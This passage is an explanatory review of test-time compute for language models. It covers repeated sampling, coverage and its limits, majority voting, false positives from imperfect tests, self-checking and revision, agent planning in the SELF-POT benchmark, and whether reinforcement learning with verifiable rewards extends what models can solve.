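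Programs are harder to guess than numbers, but the tests that check them also have faults. In SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, 11.3% of the problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same solution, so a wrong program might pass by chance. In CodeContests, 35 of the 122 problems that came with correct Python solutions had tests that rejected at least one of those solutions.

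### Small models with many attempts against large models with few

A small model uses less computation per attempt, so it can make more attempts with the same total computation. Brown and colleagues compared the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 at equal computation, which gives the smaller model roughly nine attempts for each one by the larger. The smaller model had higher coverage at every budget on grade-school mathematics, MATH and formal proofs, but the larger model was almost always the better choice on CodeContests.

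On SWE-bench Lite, five attempts per bug with DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct cost $10.80 for the whole benchmark and fixed 29.6% of the bugs, while one attempt per bug with GPT-4o cost $39 and fixed 24.0%. The share of bugs that the DeepSeek model fixed in at least one attempt rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best published system at the time had fixed 43% with a single attempt. These prices are long out of date, but the trade-off between model strength and number of attempts still exists.

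These comparisons leave out the cost of training. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, included it. They compared PaLM 2-S\*, a Google model, with one that had about 14 times as many parameters and gave a single answer. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and generating text takes about two. A model with $M$ times the parameters costs $M$ times as much both to train and to run. If the developer spends the same total on the smaller model, its computation per answer can grow by a factor of

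$$M + 3\,\frac{D_{\text{train}}}{D_{\text{answer}}}\,(M-1),$$

where $D_{\text{train}}$ is the number of tokens in training and $D_{\text{answer}}$ the number that the developer expects the model to generate over its lifetime. With $M = 14$, the factor is about 258 if the model will generate 0.16 tokens for each training token, 63 if it will generate 0.79, and 16 if it will generate 22. A heavily used model therefore has much less extra computation available per answer.

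Snell and colleagues had a smaller model attempt each of 500 MATH questions 2,048 times and sorted the questions into five difficulty levels by its success rate. They then used extra computation for whichever method worked best at each level, either revising answers or searching among partial solutions. On the easy and medium questions, the smaller model often beat a larger one, especially when the models would get little use. On the hardest questions, extra computation barely helped the smaller model, and the larger one did better.

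This fits the success-rate account. More attempts can help when each has a small chance of success, but they do little when that chance is close to zero. A larger model can raise the chance. "Hard" here means hard for the smaller model, so a different smaller model would change which problems count as hard.

The smaller model also needed fine-tuning, because prompting alone did not make it good at revising or checking solutions. Snell and colleagues trained a separate version for each task, and they did not count the 2,048 attempts used to measure difficulty toward its compute budget. They tested only one small model on one benchmark. The study shows that extra computation can sometimes replace size, but not which of the two models would gain more from the same technique, because the larger one got no extra attempts.

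*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a 1-billion-parameter model beat a 405-billion-parameter one on MATH-500. It also reports that, with a suitable strategy, a 3-billion model beat the 405-billion one and a 7-billion model beat OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 on both MATH-500 and the 2024 AIME contest.

The "1B" in the title refers only to the size of the model that writes the solutions. A second model, called a process reward model, scores each step of a solution so that the search can keep the promising ones. The best strategy depended heavily on the reward model, as well as on the model writing the solutions and the difficulty of the problem. Part of the ability therefore comes from the reward model, and a fair comparison would include its size and training. With a poor reward model, the same 1-billion-parameter model could lose much of its advantage.

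The choice of problems also matters. Small models often have some chance of solving the questions in MATH-500, the same set that Snell and colleagues used. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 98% of a sample of 128 MATH problems correctly at least once in 10,000 attempts. Fang and colleagues found that many MATH-500 questions also appear in open training datasets. On the harder AIME, the smallest model that the paper reports beating the 405-billion-parameter model has 3 billion parameters. The result isn't wrong, but it probably would not carry over to problems that the small model almost never solves.

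### Newer models and wider comparisons

Most of these studies used models from 2024 or earlier. More recently, *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation with Evolving In-Context Demonstrations* (2026) reported that coverage on the science questions of GPQA Diamond rose from 65.2% with one attempt to 72.7% with two, 79.8% with four and 85.9% with eight. Each doubling of attempts removed between 22% and 30% of the remaining failures. If every question had the same 65.2% success rate, coverage would have reached 99.98% with eight attempts, so stronger models evidently still nearly always fail on many questions.

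GPQA is a poor test of coverage, however, because its questions have four answer options. A model that guessed at random would score 25% with one attempt and 90% with eight, more than the capable model's 85.9%. It would also gain 65 points from repeated sampling, while the capable model gains only 21. Coverage is therefore useful for comparing weak and strong models only when correct answers are hard to guess.

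The paper mainly aimed to make extra attempts more useful by changing the prompt between them. Its method first finds the questions a model can already answer, then shows the model those solutions when it retries similar questions. Eight attempts with prompts built from similar questions covered 87.9% of GPQA Diamond, against 85.9% with a fixed prompt, a difference of four questions out of 198. The idea is sound in principle because a new prompt can raise a success rate that more attempts would leave unchanged. But the full method uses the correct answers to decide which questions the model has solved, so an ordinary user would need some other check.

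Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, compared strategies more broadly, generating over 30 billion tokens with eight open models of 7 to 235 billion parameters on four reasoning datasets. No strategy was best in every case. Reasoning models fell into two groups, short-horizon and long-horizon, according to how their reasoning quality varied with problem difficulty and reasoning length. For a given type of model, the best achievable score rose steadily with the compute budget.

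The steady rise may be partly true by definition, because the best result can't get worse if a larger compute budget still permits every strategy that a smaller one does. The two groups of reasoning models are more relevant here because they suggest that neither size nor average score alone will predict how a model responds to extra computation. If every model in an experiment gets the same strategy, researchers could mistake a poor match between strategy and model for a lack of capability. Agarwal and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the strategy by model type, problem difficulty and compute budget.

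### GPT-4o on ARC-AGI

In June 2024, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research applied repeated sampling to ARC-AGI, a benchmark of grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a transformation, and the solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Greenblatt had GPT-4o write thousands of short Python programs for each puzzle and kept those that reproduced every example exactly. He reached about 50% on the public evaluation set. Brown and colleagues note that his score rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of samples, so each doubling added about the same number of points.

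The check could confirm only that a program fit the examples exactly. Such a program could still transform the new grid wrongly, so finding one did not always solve the puzzle. The puzzles were also public before GPT-4o was trained, so the model may have seen them, although the method later led a leaderboard that used partly private puzzles.

Greenblatt also spent much of about six days' work on the prompts and on ways of representing the grids, and he estimated the development cost at around $40,000. He thought the method would have done much worse without this work and would not have worked at all without GPT-4o or a similarly capable model. That would be a capability threshold like the one Pythia failed to reach on programming problems, where thousands of attempts produced no correct solution.

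Current models score so high on the original benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1, that such a search could add at most two or three points. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, has verified a score of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at $0.52 per puzzle. Its page *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) lists 97.5% for that Anthropic model.

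## Choosing and revising answers: when a model can use its own attempts

Coverage is only an upper limit on what several attempts can deliver, because something still has to choose the answer to submit. Yang and colleagues, whose results on mathematics and code appeared earlier, built their benchmark SELF-POT around this distinction. As long as the submission is one of the recorded attempts, Yang and colleagues write its chance of being correct as

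$$P(\text{correct submission}) = P(\text{some attempt correct}) \times P(\text{correct submission} \mid \text{some attempt correct}).$$

A model's score after reviewing its own attempts is coverage, the share of problems it gets right in at least one attempt, multiplied by what the paper calls conversion, the share of those problems on which it then submits a right answer. This is true by definition, but it shows at which step a gain is lost. Qwen3-Next, one of the five models tested, found the right answer at least once in three attempts on 38 of 60 mathematics problems (63% coverage). After reading its attempts, it submitted a right answer on 30 of those 38 (79% conversion). Its score was therefore 50%, one problem fewer than the 31 it had solved with a single attempt.

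A high conversion rate doesn't prove that a model judges well. If all three attempts are correct, any choice is right, and this happens more often with stronger models. Conversion would therefore rise with capability even if every model chose at random.

### What a perfect selector could add

*Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues at Microsoft Research, 2025) tested nine models on eight kinds of task, from olympiad mathematics to calendar planning, with five runs per problem. Four of the models were conventional and five had reasoning training. Taking a model's best run on each problem gives an upper bound, the score it would get if a perfect selector chose among its five answers. Taking the worst run gives a lower bound, which counts only the problems the model solved all five times.

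The next table shows the average and best-of-five scores on two tasks. In 3SAT, the model must set each variable in a list to true or false so that every clause in a formula holds. GPQA is the set of graduate-level science questions mentioned earlier.

| Model | 3SAT, average → best of five | Gain | GPQA, average → best of five | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.9% → 25.7% | 12.8 | 56.9% → 75.8% | 18.9 |
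| GPT-4o | 13.0% → 35.1% | 22.1 | 48.1% → 74.2% | 26.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23.6% → 43.1% | 19.5 | 47.7% → 74.7% | 27.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 25.4% → 56.8% | 31.4 | 62.8% → 75.8% | 13.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 61.8% → 85.8% | 24.0 | 76.8% → 90.9% | 14.1 |
| Gemini 2 Flash Thinking | 61.9% → 87.5% | 25.6 | 72.0% → 86.9% | 14.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 81.3% → 95.2% | 13.9 | 73.0% → 85.4% | 12.4 |
| o1 | 88.9% → 98.4% | 9.5 | 76.7% → 90.4% | 13.7 |
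| o3-mini | 96.1% → 99.9% | 3.8 | 77.7% → 87.4% | 9.7 |

On 3SAT, the gain in percentage points is largest for models with mid-range baseline accuracy, as the arithmetic of repeated attempts predicts. With five attempts at problems of equal difficulty, the gain would peak at a baseline of 33%. Measured in log odds, however, the gain rises from 0.8 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 for o3-mini. Baseline accuracy doesn't fully determine the gain, since GPT-4o gained nine points more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet from almost the same average.

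Balachandran and colleagues also compared the best average score of any model with the lowest best-of-five score. The difference was 70 points on 3SAT but only 3.5 on GPQA. They took the small difference on GPQA to mean that a conventional model with a good way of picking its best answer would nearly match the best reasoning model. The GPQA result is weak support for this because of the guessing problem described earlier. Random guessing would get a best-of-five score of 76%, higher than GPT-4o's.

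### Majority voting

With enough attempts, a majority vote settles on the answer the model is most likely to give. Suppose a model answers each of two questions correctly 40% of the time. On the first, its errors split evenly between two wrong answers. On the second, half of all its attempts give the same wrong answer. With ties broken at random, the chance that the vote is right changes as follows (the last column is approximate).

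| Chance of each answer (right, wrong, wrong) | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 5 attempts | 101 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, 30%, 30% | 40% | 42% | 45% | 82% |
| 40%, 50%, 10% | 40% | 39% | 39% | 14% |

With more votes, accuracy on a benchmark therefore approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. A weak model's most common answer is wrong on many questions, and voting makes it more likely to get those questions wrong. A very strong model has few errors left for voting to correct. Voting helps most when a model is often right but inconsistent.

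*Rethinking the Role of Prompting Strategies in LLM Test-Time Scaling* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how eight prompting methods interact with voting, using six models and six benchmarks of mathematics and school science. When the budget was small, some of the elaborate methods did better than plain chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting, which tells the model to think step by step. Plain CoT overtook them on all six models as the number of attempts grew, although about a fifth of the model-benchmark pairs didn't follow this pattern.

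One of their examples shows how a prompt can be more accurate than another with one attempt but less accurate with five. On a grade-school problem, step-back prompting, which asks for the relevant principles first, gave the right answer 64% of the time and one particular wrong answer 35% of the time. CoT was right 60% of the time, with its errors split evenly between two answers. Voting over three attempts raised accuracy to 70.9% for step-back prompting and 69.6% for CoT. With five attempts, CoT was ahead, 76.9% to 75.7%. CoT also had slightly more questions on which the right answer was the most common one.

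CoT's advantage is small. Liu and colleagues calculated the score that voting would approach with unlimited attempts. They used the share of questions on which each answer was the most common. CoT's limiting score was at most one point above that of least-to-most prompting, which breaks a problem into easier ones. Its lead over direct prompting was 1.1 to 3.0 points for the four small open models, but 0.3 for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 0.1 for GPT-4o-mini. This fits the earlier finding that CoT prompts add less to models that already reason unprompted. Liu and colleagues ran tree search, self-refinement and debate for more rounds instead of voting over separate runs, so they didn't test whether voting would have helped those methods too.

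### Wrong answers that pass the check

A test can pick out a right answer even when it is rare, which a vote cannot do. But if the test sometimes accepts a wrong answer, more attempts will not fix the problem. Suppose that each attempt is correct with probability $c$ and wrong but accepted with probability $f$. If the model keeps trying until an attempt passes, its accuracy is

$$\frac{c}{c+f}.$$

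The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula. With $f = 0.02$, a model that is correct 60% of the time reaches 97%, while one that is correct 5% of the time reaches 71%. Both models produce faulty answers that pass the test equally often, but the weaker model submits more of them because its correct answers are rarer. No number of attempts would let the weaker model match a model that scores 80% with one attempt.

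In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this limit on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They accepted programs that passed the original tests, then ran them on much larger hidden test sets. Weaker models' accepted programs failed the hidden tests more often, and the relation between capability and failure rate was close to linear across OpenAI's GPT-4o and the Llama 3.1 and Cohere Command families. Several models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

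In practice, the best number of attempts was often small. Models pass easy tasks within a few tries, so the programs that pass later come mostly from hard tasks, where passing programs are more often faulty. Stroebl and colleagues examined four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models and found that five or fewer attempts was best for all of them, assuming a faulty program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good. If the harm is large enough, a weak model should not attempt the task at all. These models are old, and programmers rarely have human-written tests for new code, but the limit doesn't depend on the models' age or on having such tests.

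In mathematics, a false positive is a solution that reaches the right answer through wrong reasoning. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found a gap between automatic and manual grading that persisted as the number of samples grew. False positives were more common on harder benchmarks, and on AIME problems general models produced them more often than models specialised in mathematics. Automatic grading may therefore overstate the gain from more samples most when the problems are hard for the model.

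### When the model is its own judge

Where no test exists, the model can grade its own attempts. This could work because checking a solution is often easier than finding one. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, defined the generation–verification gap as the rise in accuracy when a checker discards the answers it rates poorly. If accuracy on a question is $a$ before this filtering and $a'$ after it, then

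$$\text{gap} = a' - a, \qquad \text{relative gap} = \frac{a'-a}{1-a}.$$

A rise from 50% to 60% and one from 90% to 92% both have a relative gap of 20%, because each removes a fifth of the errors.

Researchers drew 128 answers per question from pretrained models in seven generations of the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, and had each model rate its own answers. On two mathematics benchmarks, the smallest models gained nothing from most ways of checking. When models reasoned before giving a score, the relative gap in accuracy between checked and unchecked answers rose steadily and roughly linearly with the logarithm of pretraining compute, though the slope differed between families. The gap in percentage points showed no such trend.

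A second experiment, in which one model checked another's answers, helps explain why. A stronger checker raised the gap when the generator stayed the same, while a stronger generator lowered it when the checker stayed the same, presumably because a good model's remaining errors are harder to spot. When a model checks itself, both effects apply, so the gap in percentage points can stay flat or peak as models get stronger. Combining three ways of checking raised the accuracy of Qwen2 models by 3.1 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 7.6 at 1.5 billion, 5.5 at 7 billion and 3.7 at 72 billion. Using a small model to check a larger one takes little compute, but Song and colleagues found that it did not always produce a gain.

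The gain from self-checking also depends on the task. On trivia questions, no Qwen2 model gained as much as one point, since recognising the right answer takes the same knowledge as recalling it. On 4-by-4 Sudoku, where checking a grid is far simpler than filling it, the largest Qwen2 model, with 72 billion parameters, went from 9% to 26%. The three smaller models gained nothing, evidently because they couldn't carry out the check.

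SELF-POT provides newer evidence from models trained for reasoning. In the mathematics test described earlier, each model chose among three of its own solutions, and Yang and colleagues later applied a majority vote to the same answers. The table gives the number of problems out of 60.

| Model | One attempt | Some attempt of three correct | Model's own choice | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
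| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 46 | 54 | 52 | 50 |
| GLM-5 | 39 | 44 | 41 | 41 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32 | 42 | 35 | 34 |
| Qwen3-Next | 31 | 38 | 30 | 31 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 25 | 31 | 27 | 26 |

Coverage exceeded the single-attempt score by five to ten problems for every model. With self-judging, Flash, the strongest model, gained six of a possible eight problems, while the other four together gained six of a possible 28. Voting, which involves no judgement, shows much the same contrast (four of eight against five of 28), so Flash's advantage may lie mainly in reaching the right answer more consistently rather than in judging better. Across all models, self-judging produced 185 correct submissions and voting 182, but voting cost 12 to 21% less. Eight sets of answers, seven of them GLM-5's, are missing because of technical failures and count as wrong.

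### The arithmetic of revision

Revision can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Let $p$ be the accuracy of the first answers, $r$ the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and $d$ the share of right answers that it spoils. The wrong answers make up $1-p$ of the total, so repairs add $(1-p)r$ to the score, and spoiled answers subtract $pd$. The change is

$$\Delta = (1-p)\,r - p\,d = r - p\,(r+d),$$

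which is positive only if $p < r/(r+d)$.

If a revision procedure repairs 20% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of right ones, a model that starts at 30% accuracy gains 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.1, or 11 points. A model that starts at 90% changes by 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.1, a loss of 7 points. Revision breaks even at a starting accuracy of 67%. If both rates stay fixed, the benefit of revision falls linearly as starting accuracy rises. A better model might spoil fewer answers, but at 90% accuracy the repair rate must be more than nine times the spoiling rate for revision to help.

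Earlier results fit this pattern. Nearly all of Claude's first answers to Xia and colleagues' puzzles were wrong, so self-refinement had almost no correct answers to make worse. Liu and colleagues reported that repeated self-refinement performed poorly on their benchmarks, where most first answers were right.

Two models with the same starting score can respond in opposite ways to a method that replaces their first answers. The formula applies to any such method, including voting. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, 2026) counted the answers that voting over 20 attempts repaired and spoiled on 100 grade-school problems. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both started at 78%. Voting repaired 18 of GPT-5.2's 22 wrong answers and spoiled 10 right ones, a net gain of eight. For Claude, it repaired 14 and spoiled 18, a net loss of four. Neither change in accuracy was statistically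 significant. The baselines are also suspiciously low, which truncated or misread answers could easily explain. Qwen2.5-7B, a far smaller model, reached 88.6% on the same benchmark in Pushkin and colleagues' test.

In SELF-POT, revision changed almost nothing on mathematics and code. The model criticised its answer and rewrote it only if it found a fault. Only Flash and Qwen3-Next had enough context for this, so there were 320 runs in all.

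| Model and task | Right at first | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash, mathematics | 46 of 60 | 2 of 14 | 0 of 46 |
| Qwen3-Next, mathematics | 31 of 60 | 0 of 29 | 1 of 31 |
| Flash, code | 99 of 100 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 99 |
| Qwen3-Next, code | 76 of 100 | 0 of 24 | 0 of 76 |

Even these four changes overstate the effect of revision, because two of them involved running out of tokens. One of Flash's repairs replaced an answer that had run out of tokens, and its one loss occurred because the critique ran out of tokens and the program then submitted nothing. The other two changes were one repair and one error. Revision added only about 20% to Qwen3-Next's cost on mathematics, so the model probably approved most of its wrong answers without rewriting them.

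### Code: the same attempts, chosen differently

SELF-POT's programming tasks come with a few public examples of correct input and output. On these tasks, the method of choosing a program could determine whether scores rose or fell. Keeping whichever of two programs passed more public examples gained 31 correct answers across the five models and lost none. This is the method that raised GLM-5's score from 66% to 81%. When the model itself chose among three programs, the average score fell by 8.6 points.

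Yang and colleagues then tried two other ways of choosing from the same sets of three programs. The first submitted the judge's choice, or the first non-empty attempt if the judge returned nothing usable. The second used public examples instead of the judge. The table gives correct submissions out of 100.

| Model | One attempt | Some attempt of three correct | Judge | Judge with fallback | Public examples |
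|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 66 | 88 | 55 | 78 | 87 |
| Qwen3-Next | 76 | 83 | 75 | 76 | 82 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 87 | 93 | 81 | 90 | 91 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91 | 94 | 69 | 94 | 94 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 99 | 99 | 96 | 99 | 99 |

Most of the judge's losses occurred because the selection stage produced no valid choice. This happened on 64 of the 81 tasks that the models lost despite having written a correct program. The fallback recovered 61 correct submissions without extra compute and turned the average loss into a gain of 3.6 points. Selecting with public examples raised the gain to 6.8 points and yielded a correct submission on all but four of the 457 tasks with at least one correct attempt. On the 98 tasks with both correct and incorrect programs, this method selected a correct one 94 times, compared with 78 for the judge with fallback.

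With public examples, the gain falls steadily as the baseline rises, from 21 points for GLM-5 to none for Flash. Flash had little room to improve, which explains its result, but limited room doesn't explain why GLM-5 eliminated 62% of its failures while Qwen3-Next eliminated 25%. GLM-5 seems to have failed many tasks that it could solve on another try. Some of its failures may have been empty or truncated answers, which a second attempt would replace.

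With the judge alone, the changes were −11, −1, −6, −22 and −3 points, in table order, with no clear relation to capability. The models had written enough correct programs for a gain, but an evaluator who saw only these numbers might conclude that extra attempts harm programming.

### Agent tasks and plans that never ran

A model can't choose among finished attempts when each attempt changes the environment and the changes can't be reset. The 160 workflow tasks in SELF-POT require a model to operate simulated apps, which the harness did not let it reset. For the parallel method, each model therefore drafted two plans, chose one, and carried out only that plan.

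| Model | One attempt | Two plans, one carried out | Tasks gained / lost | Cost relative to one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 48.7% | 51.2% | 34 / 30 | 1.0 |
| GLM-5 | 13.8% | 6.9% | 9 / 20 | 0.6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 11.9% | 0.6% | 1 / 19 | under 0.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9.4% | 1.9% | 2 / 14 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-Next | 0.0% | 1.9% | 3 / 0 | 0.8 |

In the table, a strong model scores higher with planning and weaker ones score lower. But MiniMax failed at a required stage in 159 of 160 runs and GPT-OSS in 117. Often they gave no final plan, or wrote a tool call where the program expected a plan or a choice. Their scores show that they couldn't follow this procedure through this interface, but not whether comparing two plans would help them. Planning involves no actions, so the harness could have fallen back on an ordinary attempt whenever planning failed, which would probably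 have prevented most of the loss.

The contrast between GLM-5 and Flash is also weaker than it looks. GLM-5's runs with two plans cost less than its ordinary runs, so some of them probably stopped early too. GLM-5's loss is borderline even before correcting for the study's many comparisons (p ≈ 0.06), and Flash's net gain of four tasks could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.7).

Flash's result with self-review is stronger evidence of harm. When the model reviewed its progress after every two turns, it completed 55 of the 160 workflows instead of 78, gaining 11 and losing 34. The difference remained significant after correction. A mistaken review may be more harmful here than in mathematics, because the actions it prompts can't always be undone.

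The 30 command-line tasks were too hard to reveal much about gains. Flash solved three tasks with one attempt and the same number with either parallel method, while the other four models solved none with one attempt. Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger reference model that always made one attempt per task, solved 13.

A large gain also doesn't make a model the best choice. With two attempts per programming task, GLM-5 scored 18 points lower than Flash did with one, and cost about 16 times as much. On mathematics, Flash solved at best 52 of 60 problems at $0.176 per problem, while Opus solved 57 in one attempt at $0.103. At DeepSeek's off-peak prices, which are about half as high, Flash would have been slightly cheaper than Opus but still less accurate.

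## Trained reasoning: what the pretrained model contributes

Unlike voting and revision, which use a model as it is, reasoning training changes the model so that one long answer contains much of the trying and checking that a program would otherwise have to organise. How much a model gains from this training depends on what it could do beforehand, and its score before training measures only part of that ability.

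### How training lengthens answers

The usual way to train a model to reason is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes several answers to a problem, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The algorithm then makes the text of correct answers more likely and the text of wrong ones less likely. Answers can get longer without an explicit reward for length, because if the model is right more often when it checks its work, checking becomes more common.

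Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained the pretrained model Qwen3-4B this way. Its average answer to an AIME problem grew from 3,248 to 6,504 tokens, and its score on 120 such problems rose from 10.0% to 19.3%. Training doesn't always lengthen answers this much. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average answer on the easier MATH-500 grew only from 600 to 671 tokens.

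The algorithm can reinforce only what the model already writes. GRPO, a widely used version, compares each answer's reward with the average for the same problem, so it learns nothing from a problem if all the answers are wrong or all are right. With eight answers per problem and a success rate of $p$, the chance of a mixture is

$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8.$$

That is 99% for a problem the model solves half the time, 8% for one it solves once in 100 tries, and 0.08% for one it solves once in 10,000. The model therefore learns almost nothing from the problems that most need new reasoning. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) tries to overcome this difficulty. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites a similar theoretical result by Foster and colleagues, that in many cases reinforcement learning can succeed only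 if the pretrained model already has a reasonable probability of giving good answers.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows this dependence within a single model. It applied the same kind of training, on synthetic grade-school problems, to versions of OLMo-2 saved at successive points in its development. Early versions barely improved even with correct rewards, but later ones improved a good deal. Differences between developers cannot explain this result, so it is good evidence that the gain from reasoning training rises with capability when a model starts near zero.

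### Trained models against pretrained models with many attempts

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR teaches a model anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models' coverage before and after RLVR in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they used pretrained Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B. They gave both versions of each model the same prompt, without solved examples, and up to 16,384 tokens per answer.

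The trained models did better with one attempt, but the pretrained models passed them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the pretrained 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. During one training run, the single-attempt score on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. Programming and visual mathematics showed the same pattern, although most of those comparisons started from instruction-tuned models.

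Yue and colleagues concluded that training makes a model find solutions more reliably but doesn't extend what it can solve. In their histograms, more problems had success rates near 100% after training, fewer had low rates such as 10 or 20%, and more had a rate of zero. Training therefore makes an uneven model more like the all-or-nothing model described earlier, which gains little from repeated sampling.

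Zhang and colleagues found a similar but weaker pattern on their AIME problems.

| Model | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, pretrained | 10.3% | 31.0% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 19.8% | 39.4% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, pretrained | 19.8% | 38.6% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 28.3% | 50.1% | 66.8% |

At 256 attempts, the pretrained models are level or about two problems ahead. The models in the middle rows both start at 19.8%, but the larger, untrained one gains seven points more than the other.

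Lucky guesses could explain some of the catching up. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. Pretrained models' answers also vary more, which gives them more chances to be right by accident. In 16 attempts at a problem, the pretrained Qwen3-4B gave 9.4 different final answers on average, compared with 8.0 for the trained version. Yue and colleagues tried to rule out lucky guesses by reading the reasoning on the hardest problems each model had solved. On AIME, they found sound reasoning for five of six problems solved by the pretrained model and four of six solved by the trained one. This is some evidence against lucky guessing, but the sample is very small. The programming results are stronger evidence because working programs are harder to guess.

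Their claim that the trained model's reasoning already exists in the pretrained model rests on less evidence. The pretrained model assigned the trained model's answers about the same probability as its own more typical answers, but they measured this on only two AIME problems.

### Problems gained and lost

An average can hide a model's newly solved problems if it has forgotten how to solve others. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts gains and losses separately, with up to 16,384 attempts per question. Its main test is of ProRL, a recipe for much longer training with measures to keep the model's answers varied. ProRL's developers had argued that prolonged training extends what a model can solve, and four of them also co-wrote this less favourable paper.

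| Trained model | Solved before and after | Newly solved | No longer solved | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Losses outnumber gains in every row. Some of both are due to chance, since a question that a model very rarely solves may be solved in one set of attempts and missed in the next. Chance could explain the whole difference between losses and gains for Phi-4 (p ≈ 0.3), but not for ProRL.

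Of ProRL's 48 new successes, 39 were outside mathematics. On three kinds of puzzle, including one form of graph colouring, an earlier version of ProRL stayed ahead of its starting model at the largest number of attempts tested. More often, training made the model reliable at problems it had previously solved only rarely. On a hard graph-colouring task, the score with one attempt rose from 12% to 96%, but both the starting model and the trained model reached 100% within 2,048 attempts.

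*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues that such totals understate learning. It found that, after training, a model could solve some problems it had previously failed in all 256 attempts. This is weak evidence, because an unchanged model would also solve some of them on a second try. In a further experiment that avoids this weakness, the model trained only on problems it had at first failed in all eight attempts, and its total coverage on difficult benchmarks rose above that of the pretrained model.

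*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests that training could help a model solve such problems by improving steps it can already do. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 40% of the time. It will solve the problem about once in 9,500 attempts, so it will seem unable to solve it. If training on easier problems raises each step to 90%, it will succeed 35% of the time. Whether that is a new ability or an improvement in an old one is mostly a matter of definition. As Wu and colleagues note, a language model normally gives every possible text some probability, so training can only make a solution more likely, not newly possible.

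Studies of the models' internals don't settle the question. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features whose link to reasoning was undetectable early in training and clear by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concluded that training alters the output without reshaping how the model represents arithmetic errors internally. The two papers examined different things, so both could be right.

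Training on a better model's reasoning does widen coverage. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had much higher coverage than its base model at every number of attempts. This matters when comparing finished models, because some small reasoning models got part of their ability from a larger teacher.

### Sampling the pretrained model differently

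If training mostly makes good answers more likely, a better sampling method might do the same without training. Karan and Du tested this with power sampling, which draws whole answers in proportion to $p^\alpha$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to an answer and $\alpha = 4$. This favours answers that were already likely.

Lowering the temperature also favours likely text, but one token at a time. Suppose a model has three possible answers. One begins with A and has a probability of 40%, and two begin with B and have a probability of 30% each. At the temperature that corresponds to $\alpha = 4$, the model starts with A 16% of the time, because B is the more likely first token. Power sampling starts with A 61% of the time, because A leads to the most likely complete answer. Calculating power sampling's probabilities exactly is infeasible for real text, so the method repeatedly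 rewrites an answer from a random point onward and tends to keep the more likely version. On MATH-500, it used about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports similar accuracy at 7 to 40 times the speed.

| MATH-500 | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | Trained with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
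| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |

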